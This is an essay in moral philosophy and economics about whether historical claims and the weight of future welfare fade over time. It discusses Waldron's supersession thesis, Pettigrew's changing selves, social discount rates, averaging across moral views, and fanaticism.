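Waldron imagines several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it. This is unjust, since F has water of its own. Later a drought dries up every waterhole except G's. If F had stayed at home, G would now have to let it in, so justice now requires the sharing that F began unjustly. Waldron thinks this is hard to deny for anyone who accepts that circumstances affect whether a group may take something and keep others out, because circumstances must then also affect whether holding on to something remains unjust.

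Waldron's main example is New Zealand. The British Crown bought most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Maori tribe Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts that settlement involved serious injustice. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, many people have both Maori and European ancestors, and new farming methods have transformed what the land can produce. He finds it incredible that justice would require anything like the original distribution today. He also thinks descendants can properly demand apologies, and perhaps at least symbolic compensation.

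On Waldron's account, the drought supersedes G's right to keep F out of its waterhole rather than merely overriding it. G has no such right while the drought lasts, so F owes nothing for using the water then, though it may owe compensation for the original invasion. If the right were only overridden, F would have a good excuse for using G's water but might still owe G something for each day of use. Supersession may also be temporary. In a variant where the invasion has left F stranded at G's waterhole, Waldron says that G must share at least until F can feasibly move elsewhere.

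That variant is worrying because the invaders themselves created the circumstances that now protect them. Waldron answers that even if the invaders deserve less, their infant children don't, and many of the children would die on the journey to other water. This is persuasive about the children, but it also means that invaders can strengthen their position by bringing families.

A long interval is also not enough to supersede a claim. As Christie notes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, Waldron warned in his original 1992 paper that supersession doesn't always happen, and that it depends entirely on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed. If the family's field is still a field and the state could hand it over tomorrow, their claim may not have been superseded, even though 76 years have passed since 1950.

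Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, replies that Waldron confuses restitution, which means returning what someone took, with reparation, which means making up for a wrongful injury and has to come from the wrongdoer. The drought may defeat G's claim to have the waterhole to itself, but it can't undo the period when F took water it didn't need. G can still demand payment for that period and a sincere admission of wrong. Even if a third group compensated G for all its losses, F would still owe G reparation.

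Harrison's view is closer to Waldron's than Harrison suggests, since Waldron treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question. They differ mainly over how much may remain due. Waldron mentions symbolic compensation, while Harrison thinks reparation may require enough resources to restore what the victims lost. A housing estate on the field might therefore end the family's claim to the land but not their claim to be paid for it.

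Waldron has also argued that entitlements fade. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson objects, in an abstract that Turtle Talk posted in *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), that the wrongs against Indigenous people are still going on. If the family's claim began to fade at the seizure, little of it is left today. But if the state commits a new wrong every day it keeps the field, the latest claim is one day old and has hardly faded. The dispute over supersession is about whether keeping the field is still a wrong, so a judge has to settle it before she can apply a rate of fading.

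### Abandoned values, dead relatives and promises

Some claims come from a person's own past. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and she stayed in to practise and study while her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. An invitation to join a band and an offer of a university place arrive on the same day. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base such a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

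Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if she were a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The value of an act *a* is a weighted average of how much each of them values its outcome:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here P(s) is her present credence that the world is in state s, Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is the value that her self at time i gives to the outcome of *a* in that state, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight of that self. The formula resembles the one for expected choiceworthiness, but the weights α are not credences. Blandine can give weight to her past selves without thinking they may have been right about music.

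Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose grandmother took hard manual jobs to pay for Roshni's mother's education and later gave up her own hobbies to teach Roshni. The grandmother, who has just died, wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance, because bringing about what dead people consistently valued can still benefit them.

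He then argues that she must give the wish some weight. According to his *Beneficiary Principle*, anyone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifice is obliged to give that person's preferences some weight, and more weight if the sacrifice was greater. The principle does not apply to someone who helps in order to get something back, because that is an investment rather than a sacrifice. Blandine has a place to study physics only because her earlier selves worked for it, so she owes their preferences some weight too.

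Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. None of Pettigrew's conditions concerns how long ago the sacrifice took place, so they give no reason for this kind of weight to fade.

Time can even make a promise harder to cancel. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Pettigrew reports that Parfit thought the person granting the release must also have a strong psychological connection to the self who received the promise, and that being the same person is not enough. A man of sixty who has changed almost completely since he was twenty may therefore be unable to release a friend from a promise the friend made to him then.

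Someone who is unsure which moral view is true should be careful about using Pettigrew's argument, because he assumes that values are not estimates of anything objective. He grants that if they were, Blandine would have no reason to consult her old values, since her present ones would already reflect the evidence behind them. A person who divides her credence among moral views is making such estimates. If she gave up a view after finding a flaw in it, her lower credence already reflects the view's merits, and giving weight to her past self's opinion would count them twice. She may still have an obligation to an earlier self who made sacrifices, but it counts only under moral views that include such obligations.

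*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives limited practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights a person gives to their past, present and future selves add up to one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that after retiring she would rather give it to charity. Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably favour selves psychologically closer to them, which supports buying the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could just as well give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better.

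Blandine has the same problem. Suppose her past selves score the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present self scores them at 3 and 8. (These scores are invented and leave out her future selves.) She should join the band if her past selves have more than about 38% of the weight, and otherwise study physics. The Beneficiary Principle requires her to give them some weight but doesn't specify how much.

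### Doubt about whether a duty has ended

People often know they once had a duty but can't tell whether they still have it. Catholic moral theologians developed rules for this kind of doubt. The *probabilists*, whose system dates from 1577, permitted an act if there was a well-supported opinion that no moral law forbade it, even if the opposite opinion had better support. Alphonsus Liguori defended this position and then, around 1762, adopted a stricter one called *equiprobabilism*.

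Under the equiprobabilist rule, a person must obey a law if the opinion in its favour is certainly more probable. When the opinions for and against the law are equally or almost equally probable, and she doubts whether it ever existed, she may act as if it didn't. But if she knows it existed and doubts only whether it has ceased, she must obey it. The equiprobabilists appealed to the maxim that in cases of doubt the party in possession has the stronger position. They held that liberty is in possession until a law exists, and that the law is in possession afterwards. Probabilists answered that liberty is always in possession, because a law can only bind people who were free to begin with.

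For someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness, a claim's history makes no difference in itself. If she has credence 0.5 that a promise binds her, the promise gets the same weight whether she doubts that she made it or that it still holds. A duty that existed yesterday usually still exists today, but that fact should already have raised her credence, so using it again to break a tie would count it twice.

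The asymmetry is easier to defend when other people are involved. A friend may keep relying on a promise after it has lapsed, so breaking it could hurt her whether or not it still binds. She is much less likely to be relying on a promise that nobody made. This is a good reason to be more careful about concluding that a duty has ended than about denying that it ever began. But the reason concerns consequences, so the averaging rule can include it in the choiceworthiness of breaking the promise.

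Without such a reason, the rule merely favours whatever came first. Even if nobody else were counting on Blandine, it would hold her to music when she was evenly unsure whether her old commitment still bound her. The rule's verdict also depends on how people describe their doubts. Suppose a judge is evenly divided over whether claims to stolen land last only fifty years. She must honour a family's claim to a field if she says she doubts whether it ceased in 2000, but not if she says she doubts whether the family ever had a claim beyond 2000. Her evidence is the same either way, so her choice of words shouldn't decide who gets the field.

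These theologians had a different rule for debts. If a man knew he had owed money but was unsure whether he had repaid it, the prevailing view required him to pay at least a share in proportion to his doubt. A man evenly unsure whether he had repaid £100 would have to pay at least £50. Averaging can require more. If leaving a pound of real debt unpaid is worse than paying a pound he doesn't owe, he should pay the full £100.

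## Choosing the figures: rates, end dates and credences

Someone who has decided that a value may fade still has to choose a rate of fading or an end date. The easiest figures to find are governments' published social discount rates, but most of what goes into those rates is unrelated to fading.

### Taking a discount rate apart

Economists usually build a social discount rate from the *Ramsey rule*, named after Frank Ramsey. The British government adds an allowance for risk, which gives

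r = δ + μg + L

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the government's Green Book manual for judging public projects, calculated the discount rate as 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%.

The rate of pure time preference is δ, and it is the only term that belongs in a time profile.

The product μg accounts for later people being richer. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people consume more. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound will do half as much good then as it does now, even if welfare matters equally at every date.

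L accounts for risk, including the risk that nobody will be there to benefit. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that the guidance assumed L contained existential risk, the risk of individual deaths and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". If L covered only the risk of extinction, a value of 1% a year would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving the next century, and Stern's 0.1% would give it about 90%.

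The terms add because each multiplies the value of a future pound by its own factor. At these rates, the factors after fifty years are 0.78 for pure time preference, 0.37 for growth and 0.61 for risk, which multiply to 0.17. Someone who copied the 3.5% into a time profile would therefore give welfare in fifty years 17% of its present weight, instead of the 78% implied by pure time preference, the Treasury's figure for fading.

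The term μ is also partly a moral figure. *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* (Kelleher and Wagner, 2018) names μ and δ as the two parameters that bring values into the rule. But μ expresses a view about rich and poor, which also applies to two people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommend one figure, 1.25, for comparing people both within a generation and across time. If one person has half another's income, an extra pound for the poorer person then counts about 2.4 times as much, whenever the two live.

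The British government recently cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, after a review it had commissioned from Freeman and Groom (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, because a benefit is worth more if its recipients may turn out to be much poorer. This gives 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%. They settled on 2% after comparing this with bond yields, survey answers and other countries' guidelines, then added 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. They left pure time preference, the rate at which welfare itself is discounted, at 0.5%, so none of the cut came from it.

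### Health, and how to count one thing twice

In its February guidance, the Treasury discounted effects on life and health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. It left out μg, reasoning that an extra year of life benefits people at least as much when they are richer. This leaves δ and L, so the lower rate still includes half a percentage point of pure time preference.

The gap between the two rates makes a large difference. The flood-defence guidance *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping* applied both rates within a single project, using the lower health rate for effects such as risk to life and mental health. Over a hundred years, a benefit of £1 a year totalled £54.36 at the health rate and £29.81 at the standard rate.

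Freeman and Groom recommend a different method. Departments would put a money value on health in each year, let that value rise as incomes grow, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. They say that a rise of 2% a year would make no material difference to the results under the old rates. The danger is that someone uses both methods at once. Take a health benefit thirty years away that would be worth £1 million at today's prices:

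| Method | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, no adjustment | £1m × 0.356 | £356,000 |
| Health rate | £1m × 0.640 | £640,000 |
| Price rising 2% a year, standard rate | £1m × 1.811 × 0.356 | £645,000 |
| Price rising 2% a year, health rate | £1m × 1.811 × 0.640 | £1,159,000 |

The last line double-counts the fact that health keeps its value as people get richer. This makes the benefit worth more in thirty years than it would be today, even if nobody involved believes that health becomes more important with time.

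### Scarce natural goods

As people get richer, they can make more cars and telephones but not more ancient woodland. If extra telephones are a poor substitute for woodland, woodland becomes more valuable relative to telephones. Some economists therefore propose a lower discount rate for natural goods.

Freeman and Groom (2016), in *Discounting for Environmental Accounts*, accept the argument from scarcity but would raise the estimated value of natural goods instead, which they say is equivalent in theory. If the price of a good rises at p a year relative to other goods, a benefit B in year t is worth

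B × (1 + p)ᵗ / (1 + r)ᵗ

today, which is almost the same as discounting B at r − p. Suppose a wood gives visitors £1,000 worth of enjoyment a year at today's prices. At a 3% discount rate, its benefit in year 30 is worth £412 now. If its relative price rises by 1.5% a year, the figure is £644, about what a discount rate of 1.5% would give.

HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) rejected a separate environmental discount rate as an imprecise way of allowing for scarcity and also chose to adjust prices. The 2026 review agreed, and suggested that the price of what ecosystems provide should by default rise as fast as incomes. Adjusting prices seems better, since anyone can see what the adjustment is for and challenge it. But Freeman and Groom accept that a good with no substitute needs a different kind of valuation, such as a price derived from the cost of meeting a conservation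 target.

British practice on nature therefore rests on relative prices, and practice on health rests on how the value of health changes with income. Neither implies that health or woodland stays morally important for longer than other things. The official moral claim about time is expressed by δ, which is the same for all of them. Someone who believes that a wilderness stays significant for longer than comfort does has to give the two separate time profiles, and can't take either from these rates.

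The Treasury recognised doubt about δ itself. In its February guidance, it asked officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for projects lasting more than fifty years, citing Stern's view that such discounting is indefensible when it involves large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. On the Treasury's figures, £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £51,000 with pure time preference and £77,000 without. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the second calculation and reporting the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. That may suit a department that needs one answer, but the second calculation is more useful to someone who is morally uncertain, because it shows how much the result depends on δ, the one term she is unsure about.

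### What the experts answered

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts on long-term discounting. Earlier surveys of economists tended to ask for a single overall rate, but they also asked about the components, including pure time preference, the effect of growing wealth and the return on capital. They had earlier counted more than 600 authors who published on social discounting in leading economics journals in the first fifteen years after 2000, so their sample is about a third the size of that group.

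Drupp and colleagues report in a working-paper version that the experts recommended overall discount rates from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. More than three-quarters found the median of 2% acceptable. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

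Welfare a century from now keeps its full weight at the most common answer, 61% at the median and 33% at the mean. The mean rate is the highest of the three because a minority of experts gave high answers. Anyone who reports "the expert rate" has to choose among these averages, and any single number would hide the experts' disagreement.

The agreement on 2% is also weak evidence about fading. If growth is 1.5%, an expert who sets δ at zero and μ at 1.33 gets 2%, and so does one who sets δ at 0.5% and μ at 1. Many of the experts may not have calculated their rates this way, since Drupp and colleagues found that most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule.

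### Markets or ethics

Some economists, including Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, think δ should be inferred from how people actually save and invest, while Stern and the philosopher John Broome think moral argument should settle it. Weitzman compared relying on moral argument to confusing one's own taste for apples over oranges with other people's.

One argument for using market rates is that if a government takes money that would have earned 2% and puts it into a project that returns 1%, it could have left people better off by investing the money elsewhere. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, also show that in a perfect market everyone ends up willing to trade present for future consumption at the same rate, so prices reveal that rate. They doubt that this is enough to justify using the market rate, even in a perfect market, partly because traders may have mistaken beliefs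 and partly because the choice affects several generations, including people who haven't been born and so can't trade.

Market rates are an even worse guide to pure time preference. Suppose two savers can both earn 2%, and μ is 1 for each. The first has no pure time preference and lets her consumption grow by 2% a year. The second has a pure time preference of 2% a year and keeps her consumption constant. Given these consumption paths, both are willing to trade a little present consumption for future consumption at 2%, so the interest rate doesn't show which of them is impatient.

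Kelleher and Wagner make a different objection to keeping moral argument out of the choice of δ. The Ramsey rule assumes that the value of a course of events is the sum of the welfare in each period. People's actual preferences easily violate the axioms behind that assumption, so economists who use the rule must defend it by moral reasoning. They must then explain why the same reasoning can't help to choose δ. A defender of markets might answer that democracy requires respect for people's preferences but, as Broome replied, citizens in a democracy also argue about what those preferences ought to be.

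A person choosing her own credences can set much of this dispute aside, because she is asking whether later welfare matters less, and she can't learn that from bond yields. She can use the yields to work out what a fund could earn by waiting, which belongs in her estimate of each plan's benefits.

### Can a spread of opinion serve as credences?

It would be convenient if the trustee could copy the survey, giving a credence of 0.3 to a rate that 30% of the experts chose.

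This approach has some merit, because most people have no time to read several hundred papers, and someone who ignores those who have read them is probably overconfident. Using the spread would also keep her from settling on the first rate she came across. *Moral Uncertainty Over Policy Evaluation* makes a case for trusting experts, which also supports this approach.

But the experts were answering a different question, about which inputs to use for public policy. Although they wanted moral considerations to carry more weight than observed behaviour, most thought the overall rate should reflect both. An answer of 1% may therefore partly reflect how people save. An answer may also be a compromise. An expert evenly torn between 0 and 1% could well write 0.5%, even though she gives that rate no credence. This matters because averaging the time profiles for 0 and 1% doesn't give the profile for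 0.5%.

The choice of experts matters too. The survey drew its experts from the economics literature, whereas moral philosophers overwhelmingly favour a rate of zero. Experts who have read the same arguments may also share the same mistakes, so 200 answers are much weaker evidence than 200 independent judgements would be.

Millner and Heal use disagreement differently. They think some disputes about values can't be resolved, and look for fair ways to combine the views that remain. On this approach, a view counts because somebody holds it, much like a vote. That may be right for a government, but a person forming credences needs to know how likely each view is to be true, and its popularity is only one piece of evidence about that.

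The survey is a good starting point and check on existing credences. The trustee gave a credence of 0.5 to a rate of 3%, but half of the experts' answers were no higher than 0.5%. Their mean answer was 1.1%, so if none was negative, at most 37% were 3% or higher. The trustee may still be right, but she should be able to give her reasons.

### Writing the figures down

For a value that may fade, these steps give a rate or an end date with a range around it.

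1. Choose the unit and the starting point. Lives or years of health are better units than pounds, because they need no correction for wealth. Decide whether time runs from the decision or from a past event.
2. Take growth, risk and scarcity out of the rate and put them into the estimate of benefits.
3. Find a rate by comparing numbers of people. If helping N people in t years matters as much as helping 100 today, then r = ln(N/100)/t. Someone who answers 120 people in fifty years has a rate of about 0.36%. Then try a longer period. At the same rate, helping 100 people today matters as much as helping 619 in five hundred years, and if that seems too many, she needs a lower rate or a floor.
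4. For an end date, name the event that would end the claim, and only then look for the year.
5. Give each figure a credence, and repeat the decision with the highest and lowest figures that seem reasonable.

Official discount rates don't help with claims from the past, because the Treasury tells officials not to discount costs and benefits that have already occurred. A judge considering the family's field might have credence 0.2 that their claim ended when the last of the original owners died in 1995, 0.5 that it will end when the last of their children dies in about 2040, and 0.3 that it never ends. Her credence that the claim holds is then 0.8 for 2026 and 0.3 for 2041.

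The lowest rate on the list needs the most care. Suppose a project produces one unit of benefit every year for ever. At a constant rate r the total is about 1/r, so it is 100 at 1%, 1,000 at 0.1%, 10,000 at 0.01% and infinite at zero. If a donor has credence 0.99 in a rate of 1% and 0.01 in a lower rate, and weights the totals by her credences, the 1% view contributes 99. The other view contributes 10 if its rate is 0.1%, 100 if it is 0.01% and an infinite amount if it is zero. If she writes zero without much thought, a view she thinks almost certainly false will determine the result. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

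If she thinks equal weight may be correct, she should enter a rate of zero and include the risk of extinction in her estimate of benefits. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the total is about 1,000 on the zero view and 91 on the 1% view. Weighted by her credences, the two views contribute 10 and 90.

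## Averaging across values that fade at different rates

The trustee has three time profiles and a credence in each. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she averages how strongly each view favours a plan. That depends on the weights each view gives to welfare at different times, so she should average those weights. Averaging the rates gives a very different answer. Half of 3%, three-tenths of 1% and nothing for view C add up to 1.8% a year, and at that rate welfare in five hundred years has about a ten-thousandth of its present weight. That would let anyone with a serious credence in fading largely ignore the distant future.

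### The combined weight

A plan's benefits B(t) are the same on every view, so the trustee can change the order of the sums in the formula for its expected choiceworthiness:

EC(plan) = Σₜ B(t) × [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × Δᵢ(t)]

The part in square brackets is the *combined weight*, D(t). It is the average of the separate weights, with each view counted by its credence. For the trustee,

D(t) = 0.5 × exp(−0.03t) + 0.3 × exp(−0.01t) + 0.2

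All three views give a benefit today a weight of 1, so D(0) is also 1. The momentary discount rate R(t) is the yearly percentage by which D is falling at time t:

R(t) = −D′(t) / D(t) = [0.015 × exp(−0.03t) + 0.003 × exp(−0.01t)] / D(t)

| Years from now | Combined weight | Momentary rate | Share of the weight from view C | Weight at a constant 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8% | 20% | 1 |
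| 10 | 0.84 | 1.64% | 24% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 1.05% | 41% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.55% | 60% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.18% | 83% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.0001 |

The two methods hardly differ for the first decade, but after five centuries the combined weight is about 1,600 times the weight at a constant 1.8% rate.

The trustee's credences are the same in every row. She still thinks view C has only a one-in-five chance of being right, but the weights on views A and B have shrunk so much by year 500 that view C supplies nearly all of the remaining weight.

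In her original choice, the 300 people she could help in fifty years count as much as 148 people today under the combined weight, so she should wait instead of helping 100 now. At the constant averaged rate of 1.8%, they count as much as 122, so she should still wait. If waiting would help only 220 people, the two methods would lead to different decisions. She should wait under the combined weight, which makes the 220 count as much as 109 people today, but help the 100 now under the averaged rate, which makes them count as much as 89.

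### Why the long-run rate is the lowest one

The momentary rate in the table is heading for zero, the lowest of the trustee's three rates. This happens with any set of constant rates. Let the rates be r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ, with credences p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that are all above zero. Then

R(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ exp(−rᵢt) / Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt)

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(r₁t) gives

R(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ exp(−(rᵢ − r₁)t) / Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−(rᵢ − r₁)t)

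The exponential is always 1 for the view with the lowest rate, r₁. For every other view, rᵢ − r₁ is positive, so the exponential shrinks towards zero as t grows. The fraction therefore tends to p₁r₁ / p₁ = r₁. Because p₁ cancels, the limit is the same whether the credence in the lowest-rate view is 0.9 or 0.0001.

A lower credence in no fading delays the point at which that view supplies half of the combined weight, though less than one might expect. If someone has credence 0.99 in fading at 1% a year and 0.01 in no fading, the view without fading supplies half of her combined weight after 460 years. Lowering her credence in it to 0.001 delays that point by only 231 years.

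R falls faster the more the views' rates differ. At any time, its pace of decline equals the variance of those rates, with each view counted in proportion to its current share of the combined weight. The trustee's rate initially falls by about 0.016 percentage points a year, and it effectively stops falling once a single view supplies nearly all of the combined weight.

The same sum works for profiles with other shapes. If view A levelled off at 1/500 instead of declining towards zero, it would add 0.001 to the combined weight in the long run, which is negligible compared with the 0.2 from view C. A profile with a cut-off adds nothing after its end date.

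### From interest rates to moral views

The lowest-rate result comes from economics. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value benefits centuries away when nobody knows what return capital will then earn. Some unimagined technology might make investments extremely productive, or crowding, pollution and slow progress might keep returns low. Each scenario has its own interest rate, and so gives a dollar received in the far future its own present value. An investor who doesn't know which scenario will occur should average those present values, and the lowest possible interest rate then determines how she compares dates in the far future.

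Weitzman was uncertain about a fact, the future return on capital, and he mentioned pure time preference only as one of many influences on it. Applying his result to moral rates requires a separate reason to average across moral views. The defence of maximising expected choiceworthiness provides one, but someone in the trustee's place who rejects that rule and follows her most credible view would discount at 3% for ever.

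The trustee also needs a common unit for comparing her three views. Weitzman's scenarios all start from the same present dollar, but she has only assumed that her views agree about the value of a benefit today. If she assumed instead that they agree about the value of a benefit at some later date, the result could reverse.

The argument suits moral views better than interest rates in one respect. Weitzman's result requires low interest rates to persist. If rates eventually drift back to an average, the result may hold centuries from now but fail millennia from now. This problem doesn't arise for a moral view on which welfare loses 1% of its weight every year, because that rate never changes.

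### What a patient minority does to the price of carbon

The difference between averaging results and averaging rates can be large in practice. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) measured it in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, using survey data on 79,273 people in 76 countries. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm from emitting a little more carbon dioxide, and it depends heavily on the discount rate. When they calculated it separately from each person's preferences and averaged the results, they got $30.5 per tonne of carbon. This was 5.6 times the $5.4 they got when they averaged the preferences first and calculated the cost once.

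A patient minority accounts for most of the gap. The median respondent's preferences imply a cost of about $7, and the mean is higher than the cost implied by the preferences of 77% of respondents. When Dong and colleagues varied their assumptions, the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195. The ratio of 195 came from a model in which warming is beneficial at first and harmful later, so impatient people count mainly the benefits.

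These are people's preferences, not one person's credences in moral views, and they include attitudes to growing wealth as well as pure time preference. The survey also asked about private choices, such as giving up something today to benefit more in a year. Dong and colleagues turned the answers into long-run public rates by matching their spread to the spread of answers Drupp and colleagues had collected from economists. They assumed that privately impatient people are also impatient on society's behalf. They couldn't test this, and the surveys Lloyd cites give some reason to doubt it. The factor of six is therefore shaky, but the direction of the effect is much safer, because it follows mathematically whenever the harms are spread over a long period and people's rates differ.

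### When one view settles the matter

So far the trustee has compared benefits at single dates. Suppose instead that she can help 2,000 people today or endow a clinic that will help 10 people every year for as long as it lasts. On view A, even a clinic that lasts for ever is worth only as much as helping 333 people today, and on view B only 1,000. She thinks it 80% likely that one of these views is right, and both favour spending the money now. On view C, a clinic that lasts H years is worth 10 × H. If H is large, its expected choiceworthiness is about

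0.5 × 333 + 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 10 × H = 467 + 2H

The clinic is therefore the better choice if it will last more than about 767 years. If her credence in view C were one in a million, with the rest divided between A and B in the same proportions as before, the clinic would have to last about 142 million years. If it will last forever, any credence in C above zero makes it the better choice, which is the most extreme form of fanaticism.

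The average can be infinite even if a person gives no credence to a rate of exactly zero. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, thought the right rate of pure time preference lay somewhere between zero and very roughly 1% a year, and that "nobody really knows" where. Suppose a person spreads her credence evenly over that range. No single rate then has positive credence. At a rate r, one unit of benefit a year for ever has a total value of 1/r, and the average of 1/r over the whole range is infinite. The average grows slowly as she includes lower rates, however. It is 230 if she counts only rates above 0.1%, 461 for rates above 0.01%, and 691 for rates above 0.001%.

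Weitzman made the stronger claim that the expected harm from climate change is infinite even if a person's credence falls to zero as the rate approaches zero, provided that extreme warming is likely enough. But his proof shows only that the quantity he adds up grows without limit as the rate approaches zero and climate feedback approaches its critical strength. A quantity can do that and still have a finite total, as 1/√x does between 0 and 1, and under his stated assumptions the total is finite. The total is infinite if credence doesn't fall to zero as the rate approaches zero.

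Large numbers of people can have the same effect as long periods. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) studied uncertainty about how to compare populations of different sizes. On the *Total View*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. On rival views, it is the average well-being, or depends only on people who already exist. Greaves and Ord proved that as the number of possible future people grows, averaging across these views eventually favours whatever the Total View favours, if a person has any credence in it above zero.

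They also asked whether realistic numbers are large enough for this to happen. In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The Total View favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. So a person should favour it if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the other view. When they considered settling other planets, the ratio rose to 100 million to one.

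A view on which welfare fades has much the same implications as one that counts only existing people. If welfare fades by 1% a year, everyone born in the next million years has about as much weight in total as one present generation. Lowering the extinction risk is then worth a hundred-thousandth of a generation's well-being but requires sacrificing a thousandth. If welfare doesn't fade, lowering the risk is worth a tenth. A person divided between these two views should therefore accept the sacrifice if her credence in no fading is above about 1%.

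These calculations assume that the rival views agree on the value of well-being for people alive now, and other ways of setting the scale can prevent one view from dominating. *Critical-level* views are also an important exception to the result. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if her well-being is above a certain level. Their stakes also grow with the number of people, so someone with enough credence in a high critical level should oppose creating many mediocre lives. Credence in views based on average well-being may give less protection than it seems to. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that when our choices leave a large enough population unaffected, average utilitarianism gives nearly the same answers as a critical-level view.

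### Setting an end date

MacAskill and colleagues point out that uncertainty about facts also leads to fanaticism, so they expect the best remedy there to work for moral uncertainty. Most of the remedies are harder to carry over than they suggest. The simplest is to stop counting value after a set date. Weitzman mentions refusing to look beyond 200 years, or ruling out rates below 0.1%. Either limit removes the infinity, but he objects that the total then depends on a limit nobody really understands. The trustee should spend now if she stops counting after 700 years and endow the clinic if she stops after 800, and she has no moral reason to prefer either date.

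An end date based on evidence is much better. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and nothing else would close the clinic, then on view C the clinic is worth as much as helping about 10,000 people today. The trustee should then endow it only if her credence in view C is above about 15%. Her credence is 20%, so she still chooses the clinic, but someone with a credence of 1% would not. This is an ordinary decision in which a minority view has higher stakes.

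The risk of extinction is uncertain, though, and it compounds over time as a discount rate does. Weitzman's original argument applies more directly to this risk than to moral rates, because the risk is a matter of fact. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the yearly risk is only 0.001%, the credence needed to justify the clinic falls from 15% to about 1.3%. The trustee therefore needs a range of estimates for how long the benefits will last, including some very long ones.

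### Limiting the stakes

Another remedy is to deny that anything can have unlimited value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, replies that some credible moral views set no limit on value. On total utilitarianism, for example, adding a happy person improves the world by the same amount however many others there are. A person who finds a limit plausible but isn't certain of it still has some credence in views without one, and those views will dominate her average.

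She could instead accept the unlimited scores and put a ceiling on how much they count in her decision. One function that does this is

U(x) = M × tanh(x/M)

The function stays close to x when x is small and levels off at M when x is large. This works even if the clinic lasts forever. The trustee needs a credence of about 15% in view C to choose the clinic if M is 10,000, but only 1.4% if M is 100,000, so she has to justify her choice of M.

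Baker objects that a ceiling hides real differences in stakes. If M is 100, a gain of 100,000 on one view and a gain of 10,000 on another both count as 100, so under the ceiling a person with credence 0.49 in the first view and 0.51 in the second should choose the smaller gain. Baker also objects that she may be unsure whether to use a ceiling. If she averages over that question too, the rule without a ceiling has far more at stake, and the original problem returns. Baker leaves open the reply that people ought to follow the correct decision rule whether or not they know which one it is.

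In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests that a person score an option such as the clinic by how much she would desire it if a given moral view were true, rather than by how much value that view assigns to it. If her desires level off as the numbers grow, no view can dominate her decision. But this method makes no difference for someone who would care twice as much about twice as many people.

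### Leaving out small credences

A person could also ignore any view in which her credence is tiny. This would not help the trustee, whose credence in view C is 0.2. A related proposal is that people should leave out only the theories they know to be false, but the trustee could not claim to know that view C is false. Baker also reports the general objection that someone who ignores tiny probabilities would treat a gamble with a near certainty of winning a penny and a tiny chance of doom as if it were a guaranteed penny.

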